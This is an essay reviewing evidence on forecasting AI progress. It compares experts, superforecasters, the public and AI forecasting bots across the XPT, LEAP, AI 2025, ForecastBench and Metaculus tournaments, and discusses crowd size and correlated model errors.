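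The case for experts is that some subjects can't be learned in a few days. Leech and Yagudin concede that people without deep training may not even understand questions in research mathematics. For machine learning, they gave about a 40% chance that recruiting competent practitioners who like forecasting would work better than relying on generalists. Predicting how a model's abilities will grow with more computing power and data requires some understanding of why they have grown so far.

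Experts also seem to do better when they take the job seriously. Steinhardt had earlier thought that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, but he based that on hallway conversations. In the XPT, the researchers gave written forecasts with some money at stake and beat the superforecasters. Selection may explain part of this, since experts who enter a tournament are probably not typical.

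Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* supports the idea that people close to the field can be well calibrated. It reports a survey of 421 people, 73% of whom claimed some professional or academic experience with AI, who forecast results on five benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks and 7 points too high on a set of programming tasks. Some respondents also gave 80% confidence ranges, which contained the result 70 to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

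This survey had no superforecaster group, so we can't tell from it whether generalists would have done worse. The respondents came mostly through a newsletter and posts on X about AI, and most of those with AI experience were fairly junior. Many already believed that AI would advance quickly, so here too it is hard to separate understanding the field from expecting rapid progress, though one of the group's forecasts was too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in later forecasts on other questions, including those from the LEAP panel, superforecasters again gave the lowest forecasts, while experts came closer to the outcomes but were still too low.

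Others think there is no basis yet for giving either group more weight. Leech and Yagudin wrote in 2023 that there were not enough data to compare experts with generalist forecasters confidently. Sarma and colleagues add that experts cannot have a track record on the arrival of human-level AI, and that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. The XPT offers some evidence for the last point. Correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so selecting the most accurate participants would not have favoured either side of the argument about AI's dangers.

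Changing the weights would have altered the XPT's AI forecasts only modestly. Weighting experts and generalists equally gives a mean log score of −1.94 on the four AI questions. Counting the experts twice as heavily gives −1.79, and using the experts alone gives −1.55. Using the two-to-one weights for every subject would have moved the hydrogen forecast from $4.00 to $3.83, further from the true $7.50. Weights that differ by subject could avoid this, but four related AI questions and a couple of climate ones provide little evidence for setting them.

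Replying to the 2022 review, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected to setting superforecasters against experts and argued for using them together. The disease study somewhat supports this, because people who were both did best. An organiser could also train experts to forecast instead of choosing between the groups. Nobody has yet run an equivalent study on AI, with trained AI experts, untrained AI experts and superforecasters all answering the same questions.

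The next large batch of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts gave 9%. Others concern hydrogen costs, carbon capture, research spending and the share of people in work. This mix of questions is more useful for comparing the groups than another set of benchmark scores, because a single run of fast AI progress is unlikely to determine all the answers.

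## Expert panels and surveys that missed AI progress in the same direction

Some of the AI questions in the 2022 tournament drew answers from only five to seven specialists, so their median could have depended heavily on who happened to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since assembled a far larger panel for LEAP, a monthly survey that began in June 2025. A panel of that size removes nearly all of this chance variation, but its forecasts of AI progress have still been too low, several by a wide margin.

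### Who is on the panel and what they answer

Murphy and colleagues listed candidate experts in four fields. For computer science, they chose the most-cited AI researchers and people who wrote top-rated papers at leading conferences. For economics, they chose well-known economists, especially those who study new technology. The industry list had people who had worked on leading models or at heavily funded AI companies, and the policy list had research staff at the main think tanks. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend colleagues. The lists grew to about 4,000 names, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 from policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from industry and 68 economists.

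The panel also includes 60 of the 67 superforecasters the researchers invited, and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more careful than the average poll respondent.

Each survey has five or six questions, and participants explain their forecasts in writing. An expert earns about $167 per survey, a superforecaster $83 and a member of the public $8, with extra prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

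The questions cover benchmark scores, investment, electricity use, the spread of AI at work and its effects on society. Most resolve against public data, but a few will resolve against the panel's own future answers. One question asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, then corrected its wording after readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Questions like this can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares, because if most panelists misjudge AI in 2030, the best scores will go to those who predicted the misjudgement.

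### Overtaken on FrontierMath

These are the median forecasts from LEAP's first survey for the highest score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath:

| By the end of | Experts | Public | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% (September 2026) |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | 94% (September 2026) |

The superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'. The LEAP question covers only the benchmark's three original tiers of problems, not the harder fourth tier that its developer, Epoch AI, added later. Todd doesn't name the tiers behind the reported 94%, but they are almost certainly the same three. Todd compares that score with forecasts for the LEAP question, and Todd's figure of 40% for the end of 2025 matches the 40.7% that Epoch AI gives for the original problems.

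Because the question is about the highest score reached by each date, the forecasts for 2030 are already too low, by at least 19 points for the experts and 44 for the public. The experts' first forecast, for the end of 2025, was reasonable. The typical expert gave a one-in-four chance to a score above 41.3%, and the result was just below that. But the score then rose by 53 points in about nine months, passing 93% by September 2026. The typical expert had given only a one-in-four chance to a score above that level by the end of 2030.

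The size of the panel made almost no difference to this miss, which is already 39 points. Half of the experts' forecasts for the end of 2027 lay between 41% and 70%, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points if the forecasts follow a bell curve. The median of ten such experts would typically differ from the median of all similar experts by about 8 points, and the median of 339 would differ by about 1.5 points.

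Differences in response rates don't explain the shared error either. People linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI, made up 28% of the experts who answered but 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of those who answered but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the groups that answered less often, and most forecasts hardly changed. But weighting only makes the laboratory staff who answered count for more, so it can't add what the staff who didn't answer knew.

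Experts also underestimated progress on later benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on the survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The jump was less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

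The survey of April and May 2026 asked about METR's time horizon, the length in hours of human work of the longest software tasks that an AI model completes at least 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

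### Why an early proof doesn't show that 60% was wrong

LEAP also asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. According to Todd, AI solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November and was also found with AI.

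The panel's 60% forecast for 2040 was on the right side of 50%, and its Brier score is 0.16 if the question resolves Yes. The early date does not prove that 60% was too low, because events to which a well-calibrated expert gives a 60% chance happen six times in ten. If one expert had said 60% and another 95%, the second would have given the outcome about 1.6 times as much probability. Someone who began with no view on which expert was better would then be about 61% sure it was the second. To show that 60% was too low, we would need many similar questions on which the panel said 60% and far more than six in ten came true.

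The 20% forecast for 2030 looks worse, but a one-in-five event isn't rare. An expert who had said 60% would have given the outcome three times as much probability. This comparison is more informative than the one for 2040, but it still rests on one event.

The forecasts for the earlier dates reflect the prize institute's rules as well as expected progress in mathematics. Many experts with low forecasts pointed, as Mayland did, to the institute's two-year wait, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. A solution published in September 2026 could satisfy that rule from September 2028. So the 10% for 2027 may prove a good forecast, even though the Navier–Stokes solution came well before then.

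Some of the reasoning behind the low forecasts was wrong. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI did not seem capable of this kind of creative work, and others thought it would take a new kind of AI system. Experts in mathematics were no less likely to make this error than anyone else.

A survey with around three times as many respondents as LEAP has experts was further off. Todd cites this December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. The survey asked for a date instead of a probability, which may explain part of the gap.

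### Wide disagreement on the wrong side

LEAP's experts disagreed a lot, which might suggest that the truth lies within the range of their opinions. On the Millennium question for 2040, a quarter of them gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. To measure this variation, Murphy and colleagues combine every expert's whole range into one distribution and split its variance into two parts.

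Suppose one expert expects a score of 40 and another expects 60, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Both forecasts are 10 points from their average, so disagreement adds a variance of 100. The experts' own uncertainty adds an average of 100 more, for a total of 200. Across all the LEAP questions that let experts state a range, disagreement made up 51% of the total variance and individual uncertainty 49%.

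Averaging experts' forecasts cancels out errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. On FrontierMath, about three quarters of the experts expected a score of 70% or less by the end of 2027, but the score reached 94% more than a year before that. The amount of disagreement among experts doesn't show whether they are wrong in the same direction, because it would be exactly the same if they had all forecast 30 points higher.

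By the earlier identity, the average expert's squared error equals the group's squared error plus the spread. The group missed by 39 points, a squared error of about 1,520, and the standard deviation of 21 points gives a spread of about 450. Averaging therefore removed only about 23% of the average expert's squared error. The rest is shared error, which extra experts with the same expectations wouldn't reduce.

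About 23% of the experts correctly expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, compared with 6% of the public. Their forecasts affected the median only by adding to the number of high forecasts, and no one could have known in 2025 that these were the experts to trust.

The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts, although many people expect economists to be sceptical about AI and company staff to be enthusiastic. Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts, which makes 408 comparisons. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, which Murphy and colleagues consider similar to the number chance alone would produce, about 20. The groups are fairly small, so the tests could easily have missed modest differences.

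Shared sources are a likely reason for the similarity. LEAP gives all participants the same background notes and links, and participants often cite the same public facts in their explanations. On FrontierMath, optimists cited the rise from 0 to 19% in under a year and the similar history of an older mathematics benchmark. On the Millennium question, the most common reason for a high forecast was the remark by Demis Hassabis that had also influenced Mayland. Forecasters from different fields add little independent evidence when they rely on the same announcement.

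The similarity doesn't prove this, because each profession might independently contain the same mixture of optimists and sceptics. But if the industry group had useful private information, its forecasts should have stood out. Either its members knew little that others didn't, they couldn't use what they knew, or too few of them had inside knowledge. Only 20 of the 76 worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia).

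### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from about the previous 18 months with what had happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI experts, the public, the heads of AI companies, Todd and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. In Todd's judgement, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and both expected too little progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

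The ranking matches the one in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* for the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. It also fits LEAP's early surveys, in which Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts on 69% of the 68 forecasts. Where they differed, superforecasters nearly always expected less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts.

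Todd's evidence also includes revenue, which forecasters underestimated. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

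Todd's comparison is informal: it has no common scoring rule, and the groups answered different questions at different times. Unlike LEAP questions, company leaders' remarks in interviews don't come with written rules for deciding the answer, so readers have more freedom to judge them nearly right. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and nobody can score that yet.

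Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and, as a LEAP panelist since August 2025, was judging some of their own. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three fell within the stated range and two were much too low. Todd acknowledges these errors in the article. One is a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. Another, which Todd reports as a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, may be less serious than it looks. LEAP's first survey asked about the starts of 2026, 2028 and 2031, and the experts' median for the start of 2026 was 31%. If Todd's 32% was also for the start of 2026, it was only about 8 points too low.

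Checking forecasts before their deadline can also bias the results. When a question asks for the highest score reached by the end of 2026 or 2030, someone checking in October 2026 can already find forecasts that were too low, but must wait until the deadline to know which were too high. For example, Todd's own median forecast was $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Todd thinks this may prove too high, but no one can confirm that until the year ends.

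Forecasts whose deadlines have passed avoid this problem, and their errors are smaller. Experts expected a score of 31% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by then, and the figure was 5.7%.

The second of these misses may have come from LEAP's starting value of 2%, which a later estimate raised to about 4.1%. Forecasters expected the share to double, when it actually grew by about 40%, but their forecast was still too low.

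Superforecasters may not keep predicting slower AI progress than experts. When LEAP repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 nine months later, superforecasters had raised their estimates by about twice as much as experts. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. Superforecasters may have started with lower estimates but updated faster when the evidence changed.

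### A survey that came close

The AI 2025 survey, run by the website AI Digest, did better on benchmarks. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and posts, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 in a survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Half expected that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were much more bullish than LEAP's experts.

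Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
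| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which AI Digest notes was already above the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that those earlier forecasts were around 30 points too low and the later ones around 10 points too high. The errors cancelled because of how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement. If AI Digest had closed the survey a month earlier, the median would have been far too low.

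Being close to the benchmark didn't guarantee a good forecast either. Epoch AI's assessment was written by someone who had argued in May 2025 that the FrontierMath score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. It attributes the mistake partly to reading too much into o3's result.

Cybench was the large miss among the benchmarks. Some respondents who explained their forecasts treated the tasks as very hard and didn't extend the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since hacking skill would attract scrutiny. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting score of 35%, because AI Digest didn't know that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same gain from the correct starting point, their median would have been 72%, which would have halved the miss.

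The starting value for the revenue question was also out of date, because its OpenAI figure came from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion if they had started from the correct end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion. That is still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which few respondents had considered possible. Only 58% of those who gave an 80% range for revenue had the result inside it, the worst rate in the survey.

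### What separated the hits from the misses

The fairest comparison is on FrontierMath, where both groups forecast the score at the end of 2025. The AI 2025 respondents forecast 40% about a year ahead, and LEAP's experts forecast 31% only four to six months ahead, so a longer horizon doesn't explain LEAP's lower forecast. Weaker credentials don't explain it either, because most of the AI 2025 respondents with any experience in the field had five years of it or less, while more than half of LEAP's computer scientists are professors.

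Part of the difference again comes from the starting values. Those who answered the AI 2025 survey after the o3 announcement started from OpenAI's figure of 24%. LEAP showed its participants 19%, from Epoch AI's tests, which were also used to determine the result. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was about 18.7%, so the AI 2025 respondents did better with a starting value that was too high.

The AI 2025 respondents may also have followed AI more closely than the LEAP panel. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI progress are likely to know the latest results, while a policy researcher or economist on LEAP may not. Enthusiasm alone doesn't seem to be the reason, since the AI 2025 respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

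How far ahead people forecast matters more for the largest misses. The AI 2025 survey never asked about 2026, and its respondents might have done just as badly on that year. The FrontierMath score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year. Todd points out that progress on such scores tends to be proportional, so a rise from 2 to 4% counts as the same amount of progress as a rise from 10 to 20%. Someone who knew the 2025 result and assumed the odds of solving a problem would keep growing at the same rate would have forecast about 67% for mid-September 2026, but the actual score was 94%. A crowd could have extended the trend correctly and still missed, because progress sped up.

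But LEAP's forecasts were sometimes wrong even over short horizons. Its programming forecast for 2026 proved wrong within weeks, and its time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 was nearly overtaken before the survey closed. In both cases the experts greatly underestimated the next few models.

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey did best on benchmarks with a published score history and worst on revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI suggests this is because there was less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Respondents expected too little revenue and too much public concern, so their errors on those questions didn't all go in the same direction. LEAP's benchmark forecasts were too low even though past scores were published, so a good record of past scores isn't enough to make forecasts accurate.

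Outdated or mistaken starting values appear in both surveys, and they are easier to correct than people's expectations about AI. An organiser could also measure their effect by showing each half of the panel a different defensible starting value, though a panel of ten would be too small for this test. With a spread like the one on FrontierMath, the medians of two groups of 170 experts would typically differ by about 3 points through chance, so a gap of 6 points or more would be a fairly clear sign that the starting value had influenced the forecasts.

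## Crowds of AI forecasters

Adding paid experts to a panel such as LEAP's soon becomes expensive. AI forecasters are much cheaper. Most are bots that search the web for news about a question, pass what they find to one or more language models and submit a probability. In a fall 2025 tournament on Metaculus, the makers of the most successful bots spent about $1.40 per question on running the models. At that price, hundreds of bots can answer the same question within the same hour or two, so their forecasts test the effect of crowd size more directly than most records of human forecasts do.

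### How good AI forecasters are now

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some are "dataset questions" about published figures, such as a share price on a given date. Others are "market questions" from Metaculus and prediction markets such as Polymarket.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The p-value for Cassi's overall score was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large 41% of the time. It was about 0.15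 for the xAI and DeepMind systems. These tests didn't find a significant difference, but they don't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

The superforecasters also answered different questions. They last forecast for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty to make the comparison, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

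Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also objects that the superforecasters worked alone and under time pressure, with about eight on each question, while even a small commercial job at Good Judgment uses at least 16. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer. The larger group would hardly matter, since going from eight people to 16 lowers the squared error by about 6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Working in teams might matter more than adding people.

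Copying the market price is a more serious problem. When the prompt included the current price, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with it and matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored worse than the market prices they were shown, and none demonstrably beat them. A bot that copies the price can score very well and still add nothing to a crowd that already knows it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, objects that nobody has checked how much the top systems copy prices. It also points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions.

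Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. In each season of its bot tournament, it picks ten professional forecasters for their records on the site and has them answer some of the same questions as the bots. In the spring 2026 season, the professionals had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

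Metaculus combines each side's forecasts and compares the two with a version of the log score. If the event happens, the bot team scores

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right),$$

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the bot team in every season so far. The last column converts them into the probability that the bots typically gave to what happened, as a share of the professionals' probability.

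| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true difference could be around 6 points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

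Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, but the leaderboard is public.

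### Ten bots or 274

A team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals in summer 2026. Wilson also scored a team of all 274 bots, which got −12.08. The ten-bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 12% more probability than the full team did. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the ten-bot team.

This is the clearest evidence so far that enlarging a crowd can make it worse, since Metaculus chose the ten bots on different questions from the ones it scored them on. In the spring season, Metaculus gave 99 of the 297 scored questions to the professionals as well as the bots. It ranked the bots on the other questions and scored the top ten on those 99. It has chosen its bot teams this way since early 2025.

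The spring results confirm that the team wasn't picked with hindsight. Cassi's bot ranked fourth among all bots on the professionals' questions, but it wasn't on the team because its score on the other questions was too low.

The method still slightly favours the small team. The two sets of questions came from the same weeks, so a bot that guessed right by luck about, say, the direction of the economy could benefit on both. And an organiser who needs a forecast in the first week of a season has only the previous season's ranking, when some of the bots used different models. The ranking also works against the small team in one way, because it adds up each bot's scores instead of averaging them, so a very accurate bot that skipped half the questions could be left out.

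In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, and the differences between them were within the noise. Beyond ten bots, the score fell until teams reached about 50 and then levelled off. Adding the second bot gave most of the benefit of combining, as the formula for correlated errors predicts.

The difference between −0.26 and −12.08 is probably not luck. In earlier seasons, when the bot teams were further behind, their scores had standard errors of 4 to 5 points. With errors of that size, a crowd at −12.08 would be more than two standard errors below a tie.

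Metaculus added the bots in order of rank, so each new bot was weaker than the ones before it, and the result doesn't show that size itself does harm. If Metaculus had drawn teams at random from the 274 bots, larger teams would very likely have done better on average, as they did among economists and Metaculus users. The low-ranked bots made the crowd worse because they forecast badly and there were so many of them. The crowd's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts, and the ten best bots supplied under 4% of those.

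Many of the weaker bots were also alike. In spring, more than 60 of the 173 came from Metaculus, which compares language models, and sometimes search tools, by running them with the same short prompt. The best of these bots came 18th. A crowd like this resembles the earlier example of ten specialists and many outsiders, except that the organiser could find the specialists because the bots had answered nearly 200 other questions within a few months.

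### Models that fail together

Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of equally correlated models.

The luck of yes/no outcomes inflates this correlation, but we can roughly correct for it. The questions came from Metaculus, whose community had a Brier score of 0.084 on them, so luck can hardly account for more squared error than that. The variance of the models' errors averaged about 0.16, and at a correlation of 0.77 they shared about 0.125 of it. Subtracting 0.084 from both leaves 0.041 shared out of 0.078, a correlation of about 0.5. At that level, three models would be worth 1.5 independent forecasters.

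This approximation assumes the models knew nothing about the outcomes that the community didn't, but the models had probably seen some answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions for this reason, and leaving them out hardly changed the correlation. The models also received only each question's title and background, so some of their shared error came from missing news that a bot with a search engine could have found.

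All three models gave "Yes" too high a probability, by 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini, so their average forecast is about 11 points too high.

These are old models, but tests on the 2026 football World Cup suggest that newer ones also agree often. *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six models with web search, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to predict all 104 matches before kick-off. The six agreed on the result in 76% of matches. Their majority vote was right in 68 matches, compared with 69 for the best single model and 67 for always picking the bookmakers' favourite.

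*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models on the same matches and found that voting adds little because their forecasts are so similar. All four made the same pick in 92% of matches, and the probability each gave to the first-named team had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the one implied by betting odds. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. When the models disagreed, the match was usually close to a coin flip, so a dissenting model hadn't found anything the others had missed.

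Models can have good reason to agree. In *WorldCupArena* (2026), a separate study, every system predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde 3–0 or 4–0. The match ended 0–0, but backing Spain was reasonable because the betting market had given them an 89% chance of winning. Football also has excellent public odds that every model can use. Most technical questions have no such odds, so models may disagree more about them, or they may fall back on the same published trend.

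Another World Cup study, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), shows how easily a crowd of AI forecasts can look bigger than it is. It collected 28 forecasts of the champion, of which 18 picked France and five picked Spain, the eventual winner. But the 28 forecasts came from only seven model versions, each run with two kinds of prompt and two levels of access to information.

### What bot builders do about it

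Metaculus advises bot builders to combine three to seven varied runs across different model families. If the error correlation between models is 0.77, averaging three lowers the squared error by 15%, seven by 20% and an unlimited number by 23%. So there is little reason to go beyond seven, unless the extra models make different mistakes.

Several builders choose models whose errors differ from those of the others. The maker of nostreambot, which came 11th in spring, included xAI's Grok because its errors had a low correlation with those of the other models. Mantic, a forecasting company, experimented with a team of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and an open model from OpenAI that Mantic had trained further on forecasting questions. It kept the open model partly because its errors differed from the others'. A weaker model can improve a team in this way, as in the earlier example of the dissenter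 who helped a crowd despite a worse record.

Running one model several times only smooths out the randomness in its answers. Asking it to play different characters doesn't seem to add much either. Metaculus tried this with one bot and in a small unpublished experiment with 30 questions, and found little or no improvement.

Builders also vary the evidence their bots use. In the fall 2025 survey of 39 bot makers, those who used more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42), and prize winners used 1.75 sources on average, compared with 1 for the rest. No search provider was consistently better than another. That pattern fits the theory, since bots that read the same articles will share any errors in them.

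The survey can't show that the extra sources caused the better scores, because builders who add a second source probably take more care over everything else. The effect of combining forecasts is also hard to test because the practice is so common (86% of the winners did it). In the spring 2026 survey, Metaculus examined 33 features and found that none had a statistically significant link with performance after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest link was with the use of GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's newest models at the time, so choosing a better model may still matter more than finding a cleverer way to combine forecasts.

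### Forecasting scientific advances

Few of these contests cover specialist subjects. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test that does. It turned 4,760 advances in eight scientific fields, all made public between January 2024 and March 2026, into questions for six models, and it reports results for advances that came after each model's training data ended.

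The models were good at identifying how an advance might come about. GPT-5.4 picked the correct technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. Always answering "No" would have been right 57% of the time, and none of the six models did better than that.

For example, one question asked whether a study would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens morphine's effect in mice without worsening its side effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 answered "No" because such a specific finding seemed unlikely to appear by then. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029, but the study came out in December 2025.

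All six models dated the advances too late on average, by 5 months (LLaMA 3.3) to 36 months (GPT-4o). Averaging the six would have given forecasts about 17 months late, because no model tended to be early and offset the others. But much of this lateness may come from the choice of questions, which include only advances published by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster expects a hundred possible advances to take about three years each and is right on average. If the list includes only the few that arrive in the first year, the forecaster will look two years too slow.

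The yes/no result is harder to explain away. In a smaller test on 500 of the advances, letting the models search the web for information from before the cutoff improved their forecasts but didn't remove the errors. Wu and colleagues compared the models only with chance and simple rules, so their figures don't show whether scientists would have done better.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that the best AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but reports that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

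Matching superforecasters is therefore weak evidence that bots forecast AI questions well, and adding bots to a panel that expects too little progress would probably not correct the panel's error.

Alexander also writes that AI systems are weak at conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. People who work on the problem told Alexander that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on them. Many questions about AI policy are conditional, because the person asking wants to know what a new rule would change.

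### When everyone asks the same models

Many human forecasters now consult language models, so Spiro looked for an early effect on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023 to see whether the community had moved towards what the three AI models later predicted.

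The crowd's forecasts had moved closer to the models', but both were also closer to the right answer. After allowing for that, the crowd had closed about 2% of the gap between its old forecast and the models', which was not statistically significant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its margin of error runs from a 3% move away from the models to a 7% move towards them.

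The timing makes the test even less informative about the present. The second forecast came only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when fewer people used it and nobody could yet consult the models in the study. Metaculus also uses a median, which would barely move if a few people copied an AI.

Spiro's other finding may matter more for crowds that mix people and models. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters and the models gave forecasts that were too high or too low on much the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. On technology questions, both overestimated the probability of "Yes" by about 25 points. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT, but the later period had only 60 questions, so the change could easily be noise. Spiro thinks the models learned people's biases from what people had written. If so, a language model is a less independent addition to a human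 crowd than the statistical models that Benjamin and colleagues added to theirs.

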